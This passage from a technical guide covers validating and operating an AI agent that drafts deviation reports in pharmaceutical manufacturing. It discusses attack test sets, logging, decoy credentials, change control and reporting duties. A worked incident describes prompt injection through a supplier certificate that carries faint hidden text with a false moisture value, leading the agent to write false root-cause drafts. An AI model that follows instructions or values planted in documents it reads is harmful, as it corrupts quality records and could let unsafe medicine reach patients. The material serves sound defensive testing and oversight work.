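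The three criteria in 9.8 leave out confidentiality. A flaw that leaked company process data might not harm patients or alter records, so a literal reading would allow conditional approval. Section 15 of the draft requires protection against unauthorised access, and the company should add confidentiality to its own assessment form.

Repeating the same 200 trials after the fix would be a weak test. If the fault still occurred in 1.5% of trials, as it did the first time, all 200 would pass by chance about 5% of the time. The tester changes the script to pause the engine between counting the emails and sending one, so the two requests always overlap and the result no longer depends on chance. The unfixed version fails every time and the fixed version passes. The quality unit approves the revised script, closes the deviation and lifts the condition.

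The finding about pasted text would have ruled out conditional approval while the route it identified was still open, because a false cause in a quality record directly affects data integrity.

### Borrowing from draft Annex 22

The principles of draft Annex 22 are optional for language models in non-critical uses. Several of its clauses on test data apply well to attack sets, although PIC/S wrote them for models that classify or predict.

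The draft keeps test data away from a model's developers by restricting access, logging who opens the data and allowing no other copies. For attack sets, developers must not see the attacks, but testers may know everything about the agent.

The draft also calls for a record of when and how often staff used each set of test data. The record lets an inspector check that the company did not run the test five times and report the best result. A failed test also creates more work, because once developers have seen which attacks succeeded, the set has become development material and the company needs new attacks for the retest. To prepare for up to two retests, a company could have its testers write 1,419 attacks at the start and divide them at random into three sets of 473.

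Every test of a hosted model sends the attacks to the model's developer, so the contract should bar the developer from training on them. Attacks from public benchmarks may already be in the training data.

**Subgroups and sample size.** The draft asks for test data that covers every subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. An average can hide poor performance in one subgroup. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari described a classification tool whose errors were concentrated at one site, a pattern that an average could have hidden. His client afterwards required a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site whose data it had not been trained on.

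For the deviation agent, the subgroups could be five ways of placing an attack in a PDF: hidden text, visible text, scanned images, tables and file properties. Splitting 473 attacks equally gives about 95 per group. Even if no attack in a group succeeded, the upper bound on that group's success rate would be 3.1%. Lowering the bound to 1% for every group would require 299 attacks per group with no successes, or 1,495 in total. If that is too many, the company could require the 1% bound only where later checks are weak. Visible text is one such case, because the second reading of the page picks up the same instruction as the first.

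**AI-generated test data.** The draft does not recommend generating test data or labels with AI, and a company that does this must fully justify it. The justification is fairly strong for attack sets, since real attackers also use language models to write injections, and people would need weeks to write 1,419 attacks by hand. The company should record which model wrote the attacks and have a person check that each one pursues the intended goal. It should also count how many distinct ideas the attacks contain, because a model can easily produce hundreds of versions of the same trick.

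Labels are harder to justify. If a second language model decides whether a draft blames the warehouse, that model is generating labels. The draft guidance expects a process that ensures a very high degree of correctness in labels, such as independent checks by several experts. The company could have two people read and label every draft in the final test, and use the automated grader only during development.

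**No decrease in performance.** Draft Annex 22 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Clause 2.8 of draft Annex 11 sets a similar rule for all systems, that the overall risk of the process should not increase. A visible false moisture value on a certificate can deceive a human investigator as well as an agent. But a person reading the page cannot see white text on a white background, so using an agent adds this risk. The company therefore has a particular duty to control hidden text, even if the agent makes fewer ordinary mistakes than people.

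### The American position

American rules for medicines are older and much less detailed. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* allows manufacturers to use computers that work satisfactorily and are routinely checked under a written programme. In the 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, paragraph (b) of the same section allows only authorised personnel to institute changes to production and other records. An agent is not personnel, which is another reason to have a person enter or accept its draft.

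The same section requires that a computer's inputs and outputs be checked for accuracy. FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1987) notes that this requirement had raised questions about how much checking was necessary. Those questions are harder to answer for an agent because its input includes free text from suppliers.

Part 11, the US rule on electronic records, comes closest to a security requirement. Its *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* (eCFR) requires validation to ensure accuracy, reliability, "consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect invalid or altered records. A model whose wording varies can arguably meet the consistency requirement if it stays within an approved error rate, because the rule doesn't require identical output. The duty to detect altered records supports tests such as R2 and R3.

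None of these passages requires scripts or a traceability matrix. FDA's software assurance guidance gives more detail on how to choose tests and explicitly covers AI tools, but it is not binding and interprets rules for medical devices. A medicines manufacturer can still borrow its reasoning, because FDA's drug centre was consulted on it, but cannot cite it as a rule for medicines.

The guidance bases the amount of testing on the risk of each function. Its example of a system for managing nonconformances, the device industry's equivalent of deviations, has three levels:

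- The function that opens a record needs only exploratory testing, because other procedures already keep the faulty product apart.
- Users try out the electronic signature function in realistic scenarios.
- The function that asks whether to recall distributed product needs a detailed script and repeated tests, because a failure could leave unsafe devices in use.

FDA also recommends unscripted attempts to "break" a training system, for instance by deleting its audit trail. This is close to a small red-team exercise, and the results go into the validation record.

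The risk ratings cannot safely be applied to an agent under attack. FDA rates the signature function as less than high risk because a failure would delay compliance without foreseeably endangering patients. That is reasonable for an accidental fault, but an attacker who could make the function sign a false report might get a bad batch released, so the deviation agent's signature function needs scripted tests. FDA's method allows for this because it includes system security among the risk factors and considers reasonably foreseeable failures, even if they are unlikely.

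FDA refers readers to GAMP 5, ISPE's guide to validating computerised systems, for further methods. ISPE also publishes a GAMP guide on AI. A manufacturer can use this voluntary industry advice to organise its validation, but its tests would still have to meet clause 9.5.

A company that sells in both Europe and the United States can satisfy the European draft first and reuse the evidence in the United States. The draft mentions screenshots where relevant, while FDA prefers system logs and other digital records to screenshots and paper. For the agent, logs are also better evidence, because a screenshot of a refused email does not prove that the mail server received nothing.

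### What supplier reports can replace

A manufacturer buys most of the agent's parts from suppliers, who have usually tested them. Under clause 9.9 of the draft, a supplier may provide some or all of the validation documents. The manufacturer remains fully accountable and has to consider whether the documents cover the version it has installed and the way it works.

| Supplier document | What it can replace | What the manufacturer still has to test |
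|---|---|---|
| Functional tests of a policy engine | Tests of standard functions, such as whether a refusal overrides a permission | Its own rules and their behaviour under simultaneous requests |
| Independent security audit or certificate | Part of its own audit of the supplier | Whether the audit covered the service and region it uses |
| Penetration test of a cloud service | Attacks on shared infrastructure that customers may not test | Its own accounts, settings and network routes |
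| A model developer's system card | Early comparison of candidate models | The whole agent, with its own documents, tools and filters |

The system card is the easiest of these to overvalue, because its attack results come from tests with different tools and documents from the manufacturer's. Test companies such as Gray Swan also keep their attacks private, so the manufacturer cannot trace a result to its own requirements. Under 9.5, the manufacturer can use the results to support its choice of model, but not to show that the agent meets R7.

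Clause 7.4 also requires that supplier documents be accessible at the manufacturer's site and that someone there be able to explain them, with the supplier's help if necessary. ISPE would rather let suppliers keep detailed evidence in their own quality systems, while the manufacturer keeps its assessment, the contracts and its monitoring records. This is more realistic for a large model developer, which is unlikely to let every customer inspect its files. FDA accepts that an on-site audit may not be feasible and suggests combining other information, such as certifications, security documents and a list of the software's components.

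The draft's contract requirements may be the hardest to meet with a hosted model. Clause 7.5 calls for an agreed process for releasing new versions that lets the manufacturer test them first. A developer that changes a model without notice does not give the manufacturer that chance. The manufacturer should look for a service with fixed model versions and a guaranteed period when both old and new versions are available, so that it can run R7 on the new version before switching.

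## Running the programme: logs, changes and incidents

The quality unit approves one exact configuration of the deviation agent, but parts of it start to change within weeks. Vendors patch software, suppliers redesign their certificates, and the model provider adjusts filters that the manufacturer cannot see. An attacker may also find a method that the tests missed. To keep using the agent, staff must be able to reconstruct what it did, notice when its behaviour changes, and decide which tests to repeat.

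### What the log has to contain

Suppose an inspector asks why the report on deviation 1042 gives warehouse humidity as the cause. The quality system records when the agent saved the draft, but not what it had read by then. To answer, staff need a fuller record of how the agent wrote that draft.

| Item | Entry for the saved draft | What staff can find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The investigator who started the run | Who asked for the work |
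| Agent identity | The agent's own account and its machine | Whether another program used the account |
| Model and instructions | The exact model version and a hash of its instructions | Whether a recent change explains the result |
| Content read | A hash and copy of each document, with the text extracted from it | Which document supplied a false value |
| Tool call | "Save draft", with the complete input | What the agent tried to do |
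| Policy decision | Permitted, with the rule and its version | Why the software let the call through |
| Approver | None for this call | Whether a person saw the content first |
| Result | The draft's version number in the quality system | Whether the call took effect |

The extracted text matters as much as the PDF, because the two can differ when someone has hidden a line on the page.

Published lists of log fields cover most of this. Jing cites compliance guidance that lists the agent's identity, the human authoriser, the data accessed, the operation and the policy outcome, and recommends writing each entry when the event happens. Hartman adds a correlation number that links related entries, which is essential for the deviation agent because its traces are spread across two gateways, a broker, a policy engine and the quality system. Neither list includes the model's version or instructions,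 but a GMP investigator needs both to tell an attack from the effect of an update.

### Whether an agent's write belongs in the audit trail

Read literally, clause 12.1 of the draft revision of Annex 11 leaves the agent's saved draft out of the audit trail. The clause covers only "manual user interactions", and the glossary defines a user as an individual at a regulated company. However, PIC/S defines an audit trail as a record that lets people reconstruct how an electronic record was created, modified or deleted, and that definition does not depend on who made the change. The 2011 text, which still applies, also seems broader than the draft clause. It asks companies to consider audit trails for all GMP-relevant changes and deletions, according to a vendor's summary, TechnoLynx's *EU GMP Annex 11*.

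It is therefore safer to log the agent's changes like a person's. Following the literal reading would save almost no work, and the company would have to explain to an inspector why software can alter a report without the change being recorded.

Searches and refused calls can stay in a technical log. With 40 tool calls per investigation and 500 investigations, the agent makes 20,000 calls a year, and reviewers would struggle to find the few writes among them. The draft acknowledges that reviewing every entry may not be effective and calls for targeted reviews by people who did not take part in the work. These reviews should normally happen before the company releases the batch.

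Under the draft, the system should also prompt for a reason whenever a user changes a value. Ordinary software, not the agent, should fill in that reason from facts such as the run number and step. The investigator should add her own reason when she accepts the agent's draft.

### Keeping the log complete and confidential

Hartman's design keeps the log in write-once storage that the broker's components cannot alter, and links the entries in a hash chain. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But if an attacker deletes the most recent entries, the remaining chain is still valid and doesn't reveal the deletion. Copying the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes makes such deletions detectable, except for entries added since the last copy.

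A hash chain also can't reveal an entry that never arrived, like those that Jing's log lost when several programs wrote at once. That log also skipped damaged lines without warning unless the software counted them separately. Staff can look for such losses by comparing counts, because each draft version in the quality system should match one call in the tool gateway's log and one decision in the policy engine's log.

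Slow log searches can also become a problem. One kind of search in Jing's log took 676 milliseconds when the log held 50,000 lines. An inspector would hardly notice that delay, but the deviation agent's policy engine must count earlier emails in its own log before it permits another. The company should test that the engine refuses the email if this count times out.

To reconstruct a run, the company has to keep text that may include operators' names, process settings and, if a complaint led to the deviation, a patient's medical details. It can split this material between an event log, which holds accounts, decisions and hashes and which many people may search, and a content store, which holds the full text encrypted. Few people can read the content store, and every access is recorded. Personal details belong only in the content store, because they are hard to remove from a write-once event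 log. Passwords and tokens belong in neither, since an investigator needs to know which credential the agent used but not its value.

Security teams often delete logs after some months, but GMP records have to be kept for years. The draft revision of Annex 11 requires GMP data and its audit trail to be protected from deletion for the whole retention period, so the company should archive each report together with the log entries it is based on.

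### Detection and decoys

| Signal | Possible causes | Who reviews it first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a decoy credential | An intruder is searching the agent's machine | Security team, immediately |
| The agent tries to sign or to change an approved record | Injected text or a software fault | Security team and quality unit, the same day |
| The proxy or policy engine refuses a call | Injected text or a changed tool | Security team, the same day |
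| Log counts do not match | Lost entries or tampering | Security team, the same day |
| A run reads far more records than usual | Injected text or an unusual deviation | System owner, the next working day |
| More certificates fail the form's checks | A new layout, a provider's update or an attack | System owner, weekly |

A decoy credential is a key that looks valid but that no legitimate program uses. Hartman recommends placing some in the credential store and having any access to them trigger an immediate alert and end the session. False alarms should be rare, though backup and search software may need an exemption.

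Decoy records are harder to use in a medicines factory because a fictitious deviation in the live quality system is a false GMP record, which could distort a trend report or confuse an inspector. The company can instead put decoys in an ordinary shared folder, or in a separate database that the quality unit has approved for them and that no report uses.

Decoys catch only attackers who search for something. If a doctored certificate changes one number in a form, the agent still reads the usual records and makes the usual calls, so it sets off no alert. Hartman also proposes comparing activity across agents, because several patterns that look harmless can add up to a theft, but this would not expose a false number.

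Some of these alerts may count as GMP alarms. The draft revision of Annex 11 requires alarms where a company relies on a system to notify someone who must act to protect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The company would have to justify each alarm limit, restrict who can change it, and record who acknowledged the alarm and why. Applying these requirements to every security alert would slow down tuning. A reasonable compromise is to treat the first two signals in the table and the log mismatch as GMP alarms, and to manage the rest as ordinary security monitoring.

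### Which changes require which tests

Clause 10.1 of draft Annex 22 would require a company to document every change to a tested model, its system or the process around it, and to justify any decision not to retest. The clause is optional for the deviation agent, but a manufacturer has good reason to follow it because the agent's parts change at very different speeds. The table is a proposal and uses the tests from the agent's validation.

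| Change | Typical pace | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Every few months | An unused set of 473 attacks, the 60 harmless investigations and adaptive testing |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Weeks | The harmless investigations and a sample of attacks; the full attack set if the change affects how the model treats documents |
| Tool list | Months | Permission rules and control scripts for a new tool, then adaptive testing; harmless investigations after a removal |
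| Policy rules | Weeks | All control scripts, because one rule can override another |
| Document sources | Whenever a supplier or layout changes | Harmless documents in the new format, and attacks hidden in that format |
| Provider's filters | Unknown | Regular probes; if results shift, the harmless investigations and the attack set |
| Gateway or other software patch | Days to weeks | A short set of control scripts |

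The provider's filters are the hardest part to control, because they can change while the model keeps its version number. To detect such changes, the company can send a fixed set of requests, called a probe, on a schedule. Suppose it sends 50 harmless certificates every night and the provider normally blocks none. If a new filter blocks 5% of such certificates, the chance of at least one block on the first night is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If the filter blocks 1%, the chance is 39% on the first night and 97% within a week.

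The company has to include known attacks among its probes to detect that a filter has become weaker, because harmless probes cannot reveal this. It should warn the provider first, since an account that sends attacks every night may look like an attacker's.

Small changes can also add up. Staff may justify skipping a retest after each of ten minor edits to the instructions, even though the tenth version differs a lot from the one they tested. Under the draft revision of Annex 11, periodic reviews should assess the combined effect of multiple changes. A simple safeguard is a full retest once a year, or after a set number of changes.

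### When the provider retires the model

Pinning a model version protects the agent only while the provider still offers that version. Under the draft revision of Annex 11, companies should finish validation on a new platform before the vendor's support for the old one expires, and isolate any platform that has lost support. Companies cannot isolate a hosted model this way, because every call fails once the provider switches it off.

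Suppose the provider gives 90 days' notice before retiring a model. The manufacturer needs one week to assess the change, two to adapt the instructions, three to run and score the attacks and harmless investigations, two for adaptive testing, two for repairs and retests, and one for approval. That makes eleven weeks, or 77 days, which leaves 13 days to spare. With 60 days' notice, the old model would become unavailable 17 days before the quality unit could approve its successor, and investigators would have to write reports by hand in the meantime.

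The notice period in the contract should be longer than the company needs to validate a replacement model. A second model that has already passed most of the tests would shorten that work, though someone has to keep the results current. The company should test the replacement on harmless investigations as well as attacks, because a model may resist injection well and still misread the supplier's tables.

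While the old and new versions are both available, the company should run them on the same harmless investigations and compare the drafts. Once the old version is switched off, nobody can rerun a past investigation on it to find out why the agent reached its conclusion. The stored inputs and outputs are then the only evidence, which is another reason to keep them in full.

### One doctored certificate and three false drafts

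Suppose an excipient lot arrives with 4.8% moisture. The limit is 5.0%, so staff accept it, although the supplier's lots usually contain about 3%. Three tablet batches made with this lot exceed a moisture limit during production, and the agent drafts a report on each. In all three drafts, it gives the excipient's moisture as 3.1% and attributes the excess moisture to the warehouse.

The quality unit has approved the first report and released that batch, whose finished tablets passed their tests. The second report is awaiting approval. While checking the third, an investigator opens the certificate and sees 4.8%. She then notices a line below it that she had overlooked because the grey print is so pale. It reads "corrected result: 3.1%".

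**Containment.** The security team suspends the agent and has the broker revoke every active token immediately, as Hartman's design allows. The attacker in this case never needed a token, but the team cannot know that yet. The team copies the agent's machine, the logs and the PDF before anyone repairs anything. The quality unit locks the open drafts and puts the two unreleased batches and the rest of the excipient on hold. Purchasing staff call the supplier on a number they already have.

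**Affected records.** Staff search the log for the PDF's hash and find the three runs. An attacker could have sent other versions with different hashes, so they also recheck every certificate the agent has read from this supplier. They then look for later investigations that used the first report's approved conclusion and find one, deviation 1060. Its draft repeats the warehouse explanation, although the run that wrote it never opened the certificate. The gateway and proxy logs show no unusual emails or connections, so there is no sign that data left the company.

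**Product impact.** The quality unit has to find out whether the damp excipient harmed the released batch, for example by shortening its shelf life. The laboratory tests retained samples, and staff list all other batches made with the same excipient lot, including those without a deviation. The company may have spent weeks correcting warehouse humidity while it kept using the damp excipient that caused the problem. If the results cast doubt on the released tablets, the quality unit has to consider a recall.

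The company opens a new deviation record for the agent and links it to the others. Under clause 3.1 of the draft revision of Annex 11, the investigation of a significant deviation should determine the root cause and any impact, and staff should verify that the corrective actions work. The company reopens the first report, keeping its old version and signature intact. The new record describes the pale line but does not reproduce it, because another agent might read the record later.

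**Cause and correction.** The agent's second reading checked that the value in the form appeared in an image of the page. This catches white text, but text recognition could still read pale grey text. The check also accepted any match, even when the page showed two moisture results. Developers now convert the image to pure black and white, which removes faint print, and send any certificate with conflicting values to the investigator. People redo the affected investigations from the original documents.

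For the regression test, testers prepare 40 certificates with false values in different shades and positions, and 40 ordinary scans of varying quality. No false value may reach the form without a warning. At least 36 of the ordinary scans must still pass, because the conversion could erase genuine print. The old version must fail the test. Staff repeat the test after any change to the PDF reader, the text recognition or the first model. Three months later, the quality unit compares a sample of new forms with their certificates.

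### Two investigations with shared evidence

The security team wants to know who altered the certificate and whether the intruder reached anything else, while the quality unit wants to know which records and batches are wrong. Both need the same PDF, logs and timeline, so the company should keep one read-only set with hashes and a list of everyone who has handled it. Each team can then write its own conclusions and cite the same items. If they keep separate copies, an inspector might find two timelines that disagree.

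Security staff may want to watch an intruder for a few days before revealing that they have noticed, but the quality unit cannot leave a doubtful batch with patients for that long. The incident procedure should state that the quality unit may act as soon as it has told the security team what it is about to do.

### Reporting duties

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, covers companies that make basic pharmaceutical products and preparations, according to the text reproduced in Advisera's *NIS 2 Annexes Annex 1*. A checklist from NCSC Ireland, the country's cybersecurity centre, classifies such companies as essential, important or out of scope, largely by size. The details are in national law. In Finland, the medicines agency, Fimea, supervises manufacturers' cybersecurity duties, according to its *Information on cybersecurity legislation (NIS2)*.

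Companies have to report significant incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes these as events that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss, or damage to people or organisations. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) sets the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the significant incident | Whether the company suspects a malicious act or effects across borders |
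| Incident notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | First assessment of severity and impact, with any available technical traces of the attack |
| Intermediate report | When the authority or national response team asks | Current status |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | The full account |

Three false drafts that nobody had approved would probably not be significant. The released batch makes the case less clear, because a recall could be costly and patients could be harmed. The company can't wait for every laboratory result, since the definition includes damage that an incident could cause. If it concludes on Monday at 10:00 that the incident is significant, the early warning is due by Tuesday at 10:00 and the notification by Thursday at 10:00. The early warning takes little work. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* explains that it needs only enough information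 to make the authorities aware of the incident. If the company decides not to report, it should record the time and its reasons.

Personal data has separate rules. No personal data left the company in this incident, but a stolen content store would be different. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains that companies must generally report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put individuals at risk. The EU is considering a 96-hour deadline and a duty to report only breaches that are likely to pose a high risk. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU member states backed both changes on 21 October, along with a single entry point in each country for cyber and data incidents. The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that the proposal still had to be negotiated between the EU institutions. Until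 those negotiations end, companies should plan for 72 hours.

Medicines regulators have their own rules on defects in released products. A report to a cybersecurity authority does not satisfy those rules, so the quality unit has to check the reporting duties in every country where the batch was sold.

### Who does what

The draft revision of Annex 11 calls for close cooperation among the system owner, quality staff, IT, vendors and others but does not divide the work between them, so the company has to do so before an incident.

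| Party | Daily operation | Changes | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System owner | Reviews volumes, failed checks and access lists | Proposes changes and arranges tests | Restores service and runs the manual procedure |
| Quality unit | Reviews reports and audit trails | Approves the test plan and results | Decides on records, batches and recalls |
| Security team | Reviews alerts and maintains decoys | Assesses new routes for attack | Contains the attack and preserves evidence |
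| Software vendors and model provider | Report faults and security problems | Give notice and access for testing | Supply logs and answer questions within agreed times |

The excipient supplier also needs a named contact and a duty in its quality agreement to report a break-in to its email.

The quality unit cannot delegate its role to the agent or to a vendor. National Law Review reports that FDA expects the unit to clear an agent's output "before it can be acted upon". Under the draft revision of Annex 11, the manufacturer remains responsible for outsourced work.

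### The periodic review

A periodic review checks whether the agent is still fit for its intended use and in a validated state. Under the draft revision of Annex 11, the frequency of these reviews depends on risk, with no fixed interval. A new agent might justify a review after three months and then every year.

Reviewers compare the hashes of the running software, instructions and rules with those of the approved versions to find undocumented changes. They check access rights, unfinished corrective actions, supplier contracts and the results of restoring data from backup. They also review new attack methods to decide whether the current attack set still represents what an intruder would try.

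For this agent, they should add the share of certificates that failed the form's checks, by supplier and by site. A rising share may mean that documents have become less like those in the tests, a change that companies should also monitor under draft Annex 22. The share can fall even when certificates are being doctored, because a doctored value that looks normal passes every check. Reviewers can investigate by comparing a random sample of forms with the original pages.

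The draft also requires a final review when a company takes a system out of use. By then the company should have moved the agent's logs and stored documents to a searchable archive, because an inspector may ask about one of the agent's reports years later.
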